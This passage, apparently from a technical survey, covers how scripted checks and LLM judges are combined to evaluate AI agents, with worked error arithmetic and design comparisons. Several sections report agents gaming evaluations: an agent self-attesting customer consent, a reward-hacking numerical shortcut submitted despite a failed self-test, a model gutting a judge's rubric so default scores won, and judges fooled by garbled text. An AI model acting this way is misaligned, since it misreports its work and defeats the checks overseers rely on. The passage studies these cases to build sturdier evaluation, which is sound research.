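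2. A model writes a check, which consists of named values to read from the record of the agent's action and a rule for combining them.
3. The structure test rejects a check that merely hands the question back. For example, a check that reads a value called "agent_complied" and returns it hasn't settled anything.
4. The grounding test asks whether the values come from fields that the surrounding infrastructure writes and the agent cannot.
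5. The sensitivity test changes the values and confirms that at least one change alters the verdict.
6. The invariance test rewords the record without changing its meaning and confirms that the verdict usually stays the same.

A criterion goes to a judge if it fails any test or if its check crashes. Even an accepted check may not be fully mechanical, because a model fills in the values before the code applies the rule. The model has little to interpret when the value is a timestamp, but it is acting as a judge when it fills in a value like "agent_gave_restructuring_advice".

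The rule against setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's consent shows why the grounding test matters. The field's name makes the rule look like a simple lookup, so the models readily nominate it for a mechanical check. A model might then write a check that requires `consent_given` to be true whenever `customer_consent_logged` is true.

This check would pass the structure test because it compares two values. It would pass the sensitivity test because changing `consent_given` to false would change the verdict, and the invariance test because rewording the text around the two fields wouldn't change them. But if the agent writes both fields, it can record consent the customer never gave and still satisfy the check. In that case the check fails the grounding test, and the criterion goes to a judge, who can read what the customer wrote.

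Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call this fault "self-attestation". They found three cases in their own software for supervising agents, in parts that shared no code. In one, a test of a platform's installation policy checked a placeholder instead of the platform.

Their work also shows that the sensitivity test guarantees little. One of their scripts searched for invented legal citations using a pattern built from a list of known cases, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that the list didn't cover. A script like this could still pass the test by responding to a single error in a series that the list did cover.

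Rhodes tried COVER on the agent's 73 criteria, using 36 artificial records of agent actions:

| Method | Criteria given to scripts | Actually checkable | Judge calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script everything | 73 | 49 (67.1%) | 100% |
| Unanimous label | 41 | 34 (82.9%) | 56.2% |
| COVER | 20 | 17 (85.0%) | 27.4% |

COVER cut over-claims from seven to three, but it removed only about half as many judge calls as unanimity did. Picking 20 of the 41 unanimous criteria at random would leave 3.4 over-claims on average, so most of the improvement could have come from using fewer scripts. With 20 accepted criteria, the 95% confidence interval for COVER's 85.0% runs from about 64% to 95%, which includes the base rate of 67.1%.

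Rhodes also chose the settings on one half of the criteria and tested them on the other. In the test half, 9 of COVER's 10 scripts were for checkable criteria, compared with 17 of the 19 that unanimity selected. Rhodes had hoped COVER would beat unanimity's precision while removing a similar number of judge calls, but reports that it didn't.

The tests also can't show whether a check covers the whole criterion. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the script for it checked only one.

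Still, trying to write the check can correct under-claims. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that requirements that look like matters of judgement usually reduce to a fixed check. The check still has to settle the original requirement and not a convenient substitute, as with the $500 threshold for materiality.

### Why agreement with another model doesn't certify a check

Before COVER, Rhodes tried a more obvious test. A model wrote a check for each of 173 criteria from the AI Act, and each check ran on cases that an LLM judge had also assessed. If a check agreed with the judge on every case, it could replace the judge.

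This method accepted 43 checks, 79.1% of which were for criteria that really were checkable. For 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict on every case, so a script that always printed that verdict would have matched the judge. All 16 happened to be for checkable criteria, which raised the percentage. Of the other 27 checks, only 66.7% were for checkable criteria, compared with 62.2% of all the criteria on which the judge's verdict varied.

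The test measured whether a script could reproduce the judge's verdicts, not whether the criterion needs interpretation. Suppose an LLM judge accepts any disclosure that mentions a conflict of interest. A script that searches for the word "conflict" may give all the same verdicts, but this doesn't show that a word search can determine whether a disclosure is adequate.

A script that keeps matching a good judge could be useful even if the criterion needs interpretation, but it is hard to know whether it will keep matching. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model translated tau2-bench's airline policy into formal rules ten times. The researchers revised each version until it agreed with an LLM judge on every recorded decision, except where they attributed the disagreement to a mistake by the judge. On three new tasks, agents working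 under these versions succeeded in 53% to 100% of attempts.

Most of the analysed failures came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The original policy requires a particular kind of reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty translation required one for every cancellation. In the recordings, the judge had objected to all three attempted cancellations, so even a rule banning all cancellations would have matched the judge's decisions.

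The judge can also be wrong when a script is right. In *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, the judge was wrong about structural clauses in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the checks. A test based on agreement would have counted those 30 against the checks.

Using a judge from a different company may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

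probability that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false statements, both would accept 4.2% of them at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Changing families reduced the measured rate at which both models accepted a false statement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly. The statements they tested are much simpler than regulatory criteria, so the exact rates may not carry over.

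A model's agreement with itself is also an unreliable sign of whether a criterion needs a judge. Rhodes had a model read the values for each check five times, expecting its answers to vary more when a criterion needed judgement. Across the 20 criteria that reached this stage, consistency was no better than chance at identifying those that needed judgement. For example, the model gave the same answer every time about whether the agent had offered restructuring advice, even though answering takes judgement.

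### Are the criteria simply ambiguous?

The models' disagreement may come from the criteria themselves if people would also disagree about which ones are checkable. Rhodes replies that ambiguous criteria should make models hedge, but the models gave confident, opposite answers. This reply isn't convincing, because the instructions forbade hedging. Two careful people with different ideas of what counts as interpretation would also give opposite answers if they had to choose.

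Rhodes's second argument is that some models changed their labels when fixed templates reworded a criterion. GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the contested criteria and 7% of the clear ones, and Opus on 33% and 5%. But a small change of wording should be expected to change the label in borderline cases, and Llama changed its label slightly more often on the clear criteria. Having several people label the same criteria independently would be a much better test, but Rhodes had only one person label them.

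Rhodes concedes that some of the criteria have no right label. A single model's confident answer is meaningless for those criteria, so a firm still shouldn't automate a criterion just because one model called it checkable. But the remedy may be different. If the wording is ambiguous, somebody needs to ask the person who wrote the criterion what it means.

Models can help find what needs clarifying in a requirement. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic several times. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then looked for cases where the translations differed, and found them for 12 requirements. In their example, the translations differed on whether a temperature range includes its endpoints of 33°C and 40°C, which an engineer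 can easily clarify.

This finds requirements that could lead to several checks. It doesn't test whether a requirement needs a judge, since all 64 were already suitable for translation into logic. Even when all the translations agree, they may share the same mistake.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) shows both the benefit and the limit of comparing translations. One of its ten coding tasks asks for a checkout function that gives free shipping from $50 and never charges less when items are added. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. Three models each identified the conflict, resolved it differently and passed their own tests, but every version broke one of the rules. Shashank's system found these two baskets before anyone wrote the code and asked which rule should give way. It caught the planted conflict in nine of the ten tasks.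 On the tenth, two separate formal translations and all three models' programs used the same wrong reading of an ambiguous phrase, and the system approved the programs.

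## How should checks and judgements be combined into one verdict?

Once a company has assigned each criterion to a script or a judge, it has to combine their verdicts into one decision about the work. This is fairly easy when the script and the judge check different requirements. If a script confirms that an agent issued the right refund and a judge finds that it explained the refund badly, both can be right, and the company only has to decide whether a bad explanation is enough to reject the work. It is harder when both answer the same question, such as whether a code change fixes a bug, because if they disagree, one of them must be wrong.

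Designers mostly choose one of four arrangements:

| Design | When it accepts work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory check, then a judge | Both pass it | Rejects good work if either evaluator is too strict |
| Weighted score | The average is high enough | A good score on one part can hide a failure on another |
| Judge may overturn a failed check | Either passes it | Accepts bad work that gets past either evaluator |
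| Separate scores | It doesn't, because someone else decides | Provides no rule for automatic decisions |

### The arithmetic for 1,000 outputs

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are acceptable. A check passes 20% of the bad outputs and fails 10% of the good ones. A judge is more lenient, passing 40% of the bad outputs and failing 2% of the good ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by the check doesn't make a mistake by the judge any more or less likely.

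The check passes 80 of the 400 bad outputs, and the judge passes 40% of those 80, so requiring a pass from both leaves 32 bad outputs among about 561 accepted. Requiring a pass from either rejects only the 192 bad outputs that fail both (400 × 0.8 × 0.6), leaving 208 bad outputs among about 807 accepted.

| Rule | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Bad share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
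| Check alone | 540 | 80 | 12.9% |
| Judge alone | 588 | 160 | 21.4% |
| Both must pass | 529 | 32 | 5.7% |
| Either may pass | 599 | 208 | 25.8% |

Requiring both the check and the judge to pass an output keeps out 48 more bad outputs than the check alone, but loses about 11 good ones. Accepting an output that passes either one recovers about 59 good outputs that the check alone would reject, but lets in another 128 bad ones. A company that issues refunds automatically would probably prefer the first rule, while one that only wants a shortlist for human review might prefer the second.

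The results also depend on how many of the agent's outputs are acceptable. If only 200 of the 1,000 were acceptable, requiring both evaluators to pass an output would leave 64 bad outputs among about 240 accepted, or 26.6%, even though neither evaluator had changed.

### When both evaluators make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two evaluators, where M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second miss a fault:

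probability that both miss = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁)

So the judge's value depends on how often it passes the bad outputs that the check has already passed. In the worst case it passes all 80. Requiring outputs to pass both then leaves 80 bad outputs, the same as the check alone, and the judge still rejects about 11 good ones. Testing the judge by itself wouldn't reveal this problem, because its overall false-pass rate could still be 40% if it passed only 80 of the other 320 bad outputs.

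*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested evaluators on proposed agent actions and found that a set of rules and an LLM judge together missed about as many dangerous actions as would be expected if their errors were independent, while two LLM judges together missed almost five times as many. Human and LLM judges may also find the same cases difficult. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters had disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches that the LLM judge wrongly passed.

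A judge's error rate can also change with the agent being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on patches from 35 coding agents. On the same tasks, the judges' false-pass rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. If the judge's false-pass rate in the example rose from 40% to 60% after the company upgraded its agent, requiring outputs to pass both the check and the judge would leave 48 bad outputs instead of 32.

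It therefore makes sense to test a judge on work that the check has wrongly passed. For coding agents, a team could use patches like the 2,184 that passed the original tests but that Yu and colleagues then rejected. If the judge also passes nearly all of these, it adds little as a second requirement.

### Mandatory checks

In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, an agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome and the way it got there passes both a set of rules and an LLM judge. If the judge contradicts itself by listing a violation but passing the agent overall, fixed code changes the verdict to a fail.

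Adding a judge in this way can change results greatly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a judge to review the procedure behind successful customer-service runs. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, so Mistral dropped from ahead of Kimi-K2 to behind it. People reviewed 131 cases where the judge had found a faulty procedure behind a right result, and agreed with it in 92% to 95% of them. Few of the judge's rejections were therefore false fails, but this doesn't show how many faulty procedures it missed.

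Running the mechanical check first also saves money. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge would read only the 620 that passed the check.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives another reason not to let a judge overrule a failed mechanical check. When a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, the process tends to exploit whatever the judge overrates. In the systems Wahi ran this way, each change had to pass mechanical checks and then a judge's review. The systems also reversed any change that lowered the measured pass rate. Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

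A mandatory check has to be accurate, though, because no later step can reverse a wrong rejection. One of Wahi's own metrics compared the passage an agent quoted from a contract with the passage a human reviewer had marked, and failed the agent if the overlap was below 50%. If the reviewer marked 40 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 18 of them that mattered, the overlap would be 45% and the agent would fail.

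### Weighted scores

*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, combines the two kinds of evaluator with this formula:

score = λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × judge score

The weight λ on mechanical checks is 1 for tasks that rules can settle completely and 0 for purely subjective ones. For personalised tasks, the judge's weight rises with the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences. In *DuMateBench* (2026), agents produce files in long workflows, and the score normally gives 30% of the weight to mechanical requirements and 70% to a judge's rating of the files.

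Under the second formula, an agent that meets none of the mechanical requirements but gets 90% from the judge scores 0.63, while an agent that meets all of them but gets 40% scores 0.58. Ranking the first agent higher is reasonable if the requirements are minor, but not if one of them is to avoid paying the wrong person.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on a critical requirement. For example, suppose one system reads 80% of invoice totals and 99% of the other text correctly, while a second reads 99% of totals and 94% of the other text correctly. Few accountants would choose the first system, but if totals count for 20% of the score and the other text for 80%, it scores 95.2% and the second scores 95.0%.

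Lonkar would first require the error rate on critical fields to be below a fixed limit, allowing for uncertainty in the test. For example, a system that makes no errors on 100 independent documents could still have a true error rate of up to about 3% (95% upper bound).

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a compromise, a weighted average with a cap. Its system, AgentPex, gives critical, important and minor evaluators weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the overall score can't exceed the lowest critical score. If the critical score is 20, the important score 90 and the minor score 100, the weighted average is about 57, but the cap reduces the overall score to 20.

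Weighting adds nothing when a company has just two pass/fail verdicts, because choosing a threshold simply means selecting a row of the earlier table. If the check has a weight of 0.3 and the judge 0.7, the only possible scores are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 requires both to pass, 0.5 requires only the judge to pass, and 0.2 requires at least one to pass.

### When should a judge be able to overturn a check?

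If the judge reviews only work that fails the check, the result is the same as accepting work that passes either one. If the judge can also overturn passes, and its verdict always overrides the check's, the check has no effect.

Results from mathematics support letting a judge overturn failures. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, they could reject "180 minutes" when the reference was "3 hours". When a language model reviewed only the rejected answers, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

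The judge's task there was easy, because it was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the agent's answer was equivalent to it. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the check rejects 60 good outputs and 320 bad ones, and the judge would restore about 59 of the good ones and 128 of the bad ones. Good outputs make up only 16% of the check's rejections, and with this judge's error rates they would have to make up at least 29% before overturning rejections restored more good outputs than bad.

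WebArena's check is much more brittle. In Lù and colleagues' study, it rejected 55 successful attempts, or 46% of all successes, along with 174 failed ones. If the GPT-4o judge's errors were independent of the check's, letting the judge overturn rejections would restore about 49 of the successes but also accept about 41 of the failures. Total errors would fall slightly, but the share of accepted attempts that had actually failed would rise from 21% to about 34%. Even such a high rate of wrong rejections doesn't by itself justify letting a lenient judge override the check.

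If a check's fault is easy to describe, repairing the check is usually better than relying on the judge. Ishmam and Marino convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, and use the judge as the main evaluator for only two subjective goals. Wei and colleagues' error counts for desktop tasks imply that their repaired scripts were right in at least 78% of disagreements with the judge, so always following the judge would have made the verdicts less accurate.

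It makes sense to let a judge override a check's rejection when correct answers vary too much for the check to be repaired and the judge can compare each answer with a reliable reference. The team should first label a sample of the check's rejections and confirm that the judge restores much more good work than bad. The judge shouldn't be able to override a hard limit, such as verifying a customer's identity before a refund.

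The override can also be limited to suspicious failures. When an import error stops the Pylint tests before they run, the failure is weak evidence about the patch, so a judge could be allowed to review it but not to overturn ordinary test failures. *OmniStepBench* (2026) instead uses fixed triggers to send a judge's positive scores to a second judge. It found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support and reset them to zero. Often, the agent had become stuck or had only written text that looked like a tool call.

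*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) also relies on confidence. Language models judge whether a failed test reveals a bug or merely reflects an intended change to the code, and people then review the results. On 600 failures, when the models gave a failure the most extreme scores for a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time.

Letting a judge overturn failures doesn't help when a check is too lenient, because a judge that reviews only failures never sees the answers that wrongly pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a script that searches for "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The script passes "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

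Training creates another risk, because a judge that performs well on a fixed sample may be unsafe as an override once an agent is trained against it. When Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf judge to review answers that the rules had rejected, training raised a model's average maths score to 57.3, compared with 55.0 using rules alone. They then tried a judge that they had specially trained to recognise correct answers. It was more accurate on the test set, but the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. In separate tests, judges that write out their reasoning were easily fooled by empty characters or garbled text.

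### Separate scores

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) measures whether the result is correct, whether the agent worked appropriately and whether the value justified the cost. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a combined score would hide which one needs fixing.

Podivilov and colleagues publish AgentLens's six scores along with their plain average. Across 15 agents, the scores mostly rose and fell together. But when Podivilov and colleagues divided each score by the agent's average, the results carried largely different information, which is a good reason to publish all six scores.

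Reporting each score separately doesn't determine whether the work is accepted. This suits a developer looking for faults, but a system that releases work automatically needs a rule for deciding what to accept. A company could reject any work that fails one of the few essential requirements and report the results for the others separately.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier

In most of these designs, people write the mechanical checks in advance. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and run checks for each piece of work, and fixed code turns the results into a verdict.

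One task from Terminal-Bench 2.1 asks an agent to rank documents by their similarity to a query, using a specified version of a software package, and to save the fifth-ranked document in a file. The verifier receives the task, the trajectory, the agent's final answer and the files it left behind. It then works in four steps:

1. **Claims.** An extractor divides the work into separate claims, such as "line 14 ranks fifth". Claims about past actions must point to a recorded tool call instead of the agent's summary. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so it can't adjust the claims to fit the results.
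2. **Required checks.** A compiler lists what the finished work must satisfy. It sees only the task and information about the starting state, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal, such as passing the tests supplied with the task. A critic then looks for a result that would satisfy the list but fail the task, or the reverse. Other checks cover the agent's intermediate claims.
3. **Evidence.** Three more roles handle each check. The oracle suggests how to carry it out, the executor does so, and the judger reviews whether the result settles the question. Some checks can rely on the trajectory, while others must test the files themselves.
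4. **Verdict.** Fixed code combines the reviewed results.

The six roles are separate sessions of the same model, and none of them can award a pass. The code applies these rules to the checks on the finished work:

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every check succeeds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered files | Verified |
| Every check succeeds, but some of the evidence is limited | Supported |
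| Every check that could run succeeds, but at least one could not run | Partial |
| A check or its review crashes, or all the evidence comes from the trajectory | Unverified |
| Conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a mandatory requirement | Refuted |

#### Why missing evidence never becomes a pass

The code gives the verdict "verified" only if it has a positive result for every required check. A crash, a timeout or an unreadable reply counts as a failed check. If the system can't run a check, the verdict can be at most "partial".

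Wahi describes what can happen without such a rule. A model meant to improve a judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for each one. These default ratings happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores were, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system chose the broken prompt.

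Sun and colleagues' rule covers only the requirements on its list. If the compiler omits one, the code doesn't detect that evidence for it is missing. The verifier also ranks unverified work above refuted work when it chooses between attempts, so an unverified attempt can still be chosen if the others rank lower.

#### Choosing between attempts

Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded attempts each. On 53 tasks, the attempts had all passed or all failed the benchmark's tests, so choosing among them made no difference. On the other 36, Agent-as-a-Verifier was credited with 30 correct choices. LLM-as-a-Verifier, a judge that scores trajectories, got 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 28 in a published run where DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own attempts.

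The judge's scores were often too close together to be useful. Of its 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and in 14 pools the top two scores differed by less than 0.02.

But the comparison probably favours Agent-as-a-Verifier. A selector gets credit if any attempt it ranks first, or tied for first, passes the benchmark, so one that ranked all five attempts equally would score 36 out of 36. Agent-as-a-Verifier has only five verdicts and a tie-breaker, so it should produce more ties than a judge with finely graded scores. A fairer test would make each system pick one attempt, at random if several tie for first.

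The same verifier can also return failed checks to an agent while the agent is still working. This raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 11 of 12 on a FrontierMath sample, from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 of 50 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. It also made the runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues haven't yet compared this setup with an agent that gets the same amount of extra computation, so some of the improvement may come from working longer.

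#### A solution that fooled the benchmark

Sun and colleagues describe a solution that passed the benchmark through what they call reward hacking. The task was to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector faster than a standard library, while satisfying a stated equation. The agent wrote a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices that subtracts two numbers. When the numbers are huge and nearly equal, the computer can round the difference to zero, and the resulting vector doesn't satisfy the equation.

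The benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the shortcut failed, which refuted the solution. Anyone can rerun that counterexample, which makes it much stronger evidence than a judge's low score.

It is less clear whether this was cheating. The failing matrix had entries around 10²³, and the shortcut might have been an ordinary numerical mistake. But the agent submitted the code even though its own stress test had exposed a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. One case also doesn't show how many such solutions the verifier would catch. The 36-pool comparison can't measure this either, because it treats every solution that passes the benchmark as correct.

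#### What still depends on the model

The final calculation is mechanical, but models extract the claims, interpret the task, choose the procedures and review the evidence. Two runs could therefore produce different checks and verdicts, so the whole system counts as a judge.

In two of the six missed pools, the verifier accepted a failed attempt because it treated files the agent had changed as evidence that the agent was right. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. One of these attempts had imported Python's standard `sys` module when the task named only three other packages. In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run, partly because the test environment couldn't run a necessary image model.

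Sun and colleagues repeated some of the cases with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra. On the document-ranking task, Luna had verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's own ranking. Terra returned "partial", a verdict that the record supported. Luna had also refuted a correct attempt because a damaged log didn't show the package's version number, while Terra found evidence of the version elsewhere. But separating the roles doesn't remove an error that every session makes, and Terra repeated Luna's mistakes about the `sys` import and about a database the agent itself had repaired.

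The process is also slow. An attempt took about three minutes to generate and tens of minutes to verify, so a company would probably use it only where a false pass would do more harm than the delay.

### Publishing the judge's share of the score

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) borrows a simpler safeguard from wargame refereeing. A mechanical record covers everything a script can settle, a judge scores the rest, and the evaluation's designers publish how much of the final score comes from the judge.

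If the judge's share is w, the mechanical score is P and the judge's score is J, with both scores between 0 and 1, then:

final score = (1 − w)P + wJ

Replacing the judge leaves P unchanged and can change J by at most 1, so the final score can change by at most w. On a 100-point scale, the maximum change is 15 points when the judge's share is 15%, and 70 points on *DuMateBench* tasks where a judge rates the files. These are worst cases, and two sensible judges will usually differ by much less.

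Epstein notes that even a small share for the judge in the combined score can change who passes a threshold or comes first in a ranking. Suppose systems A and B have mechanical scores of 80 and 78, and the judge gives them 60 and 80. If the judge's score counts for 15% of the total, B leads by 78.3 to 77.0. If another judge gives both systems 70, A leads by 78.5 to 76.8. For a judge's share of w, the mechanical scores would have to differ by more than w / (1 − w) of the scale to ensure that no judge could reverse the order, which here is about 17.6 points out of 100.

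A small share doesn't make a score valid, since designers could reduce it by replacing judgements with word counts.

The bound also doesn't apply when the judge's approval is mandatory, because one rejection turns a complete success into a failure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the judge lowered GPT-5's retail success rate by 21 percentage points, and a judge that rejected everything would have lowered it by 79, to zero. Designers of such benchmarks can instead publish the success rate before and after the judge's review.

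## What does an adjudicator do when evaluators disagree?

An adjudicator examines the disputed case, whereas the rules in the previous section settle a disagreement by formula. In Im's customer-service study, the two annotators met to discuss and resolve their own differences. On SWE-bench Pro, AI agents investigated each task, and then a researcher decided.

Whoever sets up the procedure has to decide what triggers a review, what the adjudicator sees, which rulings are allowed and what to record. An adjudicator who must pick one of two verdicts can't correct a case where both are wrong. An adjudicator who sees the earlier verdicts may follow the one worded most confidently.

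### What triggers a review

Adjudication usually starts when evaluators disagree, so every case needs at least two verdicts. If a judge reports its confidence, low confidence can trigger a review after only one verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the tasks were to pick the better of two answers or to decide whether evidence supports an answer, which is simpler than judging an agent's whole trajectory.

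On the 3,744 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it matched the benchmarks' labels 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 matched them 94.4% of the time. On the other 1,106 items, GPT-6 matched the labels 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. It therefore makes sense to send GPT-6 only the cases JEV is unsure about. In a test on 1,610 new pairs of answers, 31% were sent to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of questions, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, so it saved less.

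### Three judges and a fourth model

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used a model as the adjudicator. They had agents write finite element code, which simulates how an object such as a metal plate bends by dividing it into small pieces. In 249 runs, an agent tested and submitted its code, but the code failed the benchmark's checks. The researchers wanted to know what was wrong with the agent's testing.

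They wrote definitions of six faults. One is testing too few situations, such as trying a program only on a perfect cube. Another is relying on general properties that incorrect code can also have. A run can have several faults, and the procedure for finding them works like this:

1. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which come from three different developers, each read the task, the agent's trajectory, its code, a correct solution and the benchmark's results. Each judge lists the faults it finds, gives a short reason for each and flags any uncertainty.
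2. If the three lists are identical, they become the final answer.
3. If they differ at all, GPT-6 Astra receives the same material along with the three judges' lists and reasons, under anonymous names.
4. GPT-6 Astra can keep, remove or add faults, including any that all three judges missed. Its instructions forbid it to take a majority vote or defer to a particular judge.

The three judges' lists of faults were identical in 104 cases, and the other 145 (58%) went to the adjudicator. Much of that rate comes from the strict trigger rather than poor agreement, because the judges had to be unanimous about all six faults to avoid a review. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 across the six faults, which implies that the judges were unanimous about any one fault in 75% to 98% of cases. If disagreements about different faults were independent, the judges would be unanimous about all six in about 43%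 of cases, close to the actual 42%.

Only about 190 of the 1,494 decisions (249 cases with six faults each) were therefore in dispute. Having the adjudicator rule only on those would take less work, but the adjudicator could no longer add a fault that every judge had missed.

The final lists contain 484 faults, whereas the average judge reported about 437. The unanimous cases didn't change, so all the extra faults come from the adjudicated ones. GPT-6 Astra either accepted many faults that only some judges had reported or added new ones, and the published totals don't separate the two. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. People reviewed trajectories while writing the definitions, but models produced all the final labels.

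GPT-6 Astra also comes from the same developer as one of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the judges are anonymous, it can't favour Sol by name, but the two models could still misread a case in the same way.

### Letting the jurors vote again

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) has the original jurors reconsider instead of bringing in another one. The software puts an agent through a conversation designed to manipulate it. LLM jurors then read the whole transcript and score the agent from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation, citing evidence from particular turns. By default, one juror has instructions to be rigorous, one to be lenient and one to look for hidden weaknesses.

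If the highest and lowest scores on a measure differ by more than a set threshold, the jurors read one another's reasoning and score it again. In "Delphi" mode they do this once, and in "debate" mode they may do it several times. There is also an "independent" mode with no second vote. The final score is the median, and the software calculates its confidence in that score as follows:

confidence = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10

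Suppose the jurors give 9, 8 and 4, and the threshold is 3. The median is 8 and the confidence is 0.5. After reading the others' reasoning, the third juror raises its score to 7. The median is still 8, but the confidence rises to 0.8. That increase makes sense if the third juror had misread the transcript, but the formula gives the same 0.8 if the juror had noticed a privacy leak that the others missed and was persuaded to drop its objection.

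The software also flags dissent when a juror's score is well below the median, but it uses the scores from the second vote. It therefore doesn't flag a juror that first scored well below the median and then moved close to it. A procedure like this should keep the first scores and reasons so that a person can see which jurors changed their scores and why.

Some of the disagreement is by design. A lenient juror and a rigorous one may score a transcript differently even if they understand it equally well, so a second vote doesn't necessarily mean the case is difficult.

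### Human adjudicators who can't see the verdicts

Li and colleagues also used human adjudication for a set of 990 items. One researcher reviewed all 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 had contradicted the benchmark's label, plus 20 on which both had matched it. The researcher saw the question, the answers and any evidence, but not the label or the judges' verdicts. For pairs of answers, the researcher could rule that one was better, that both were acceptable, that neither was, or "cannot determine". The researcher could use a calculator and run code but couldn't ask a language model for help.

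The plan called for a second person to review every item, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so instead. Claude and the researcher disagreed on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors decided those. A person therefore made every final ruling, but nobody rechecked the items on which Claude and the researcher agreed, so any mistake they shared would have remained.

JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 108 items. People sided with GPT-6 on 82 of these and with JEV on 8, and found no clear answer on 18. Always trusting GPT-6 would have matched people on 82 of the 90 disputes with a clear answer. When one judge is so much better than the other, human adjudication is most useful for finding out which one to trust.

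| | Hamdi and colleagues | Bousetouane | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any difference between the judges' lists | A large spread in the jurors' scores | A judge contradicts the benchmark's label |
| Adjudicator | A fourth model | The same jurors | A researcher, or an author if Claude differed |
| Earlier verdicts visible | Yes, under anonymous names | Yes, with reasoning | No |
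| Possible rulings | Any combination of faults | Any score from 0 to 10 | One answer, both, neither or "cannot determine" |
| Record | Each judge's labels, reasons and uncertainty | Scores, evidence by turn and dissent | Ruling, confidence and notes |

Hiding the earlier verdicts keeps the adjudicator from copying them, but the adjudicator may then overlook evidence that one of the judges had found. A team could get some of both benefits by having the adjudicator rule before seeing the verdicts, then read them and record any change to the ruling.

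Whether an adjudicator can leave a case undecided also matters. People found no clear answer on 36 of the 183 items they reviewed (about 20%). JEV and GPT-6 had to choose a verdict every time.

### How much do rulings change?

Epstein used a wargame to test how much the outcome depends on the adjudicator's method. Wargames, like open-ended agent work, have no answer key, so an umpire must decide whether each move succeeds.

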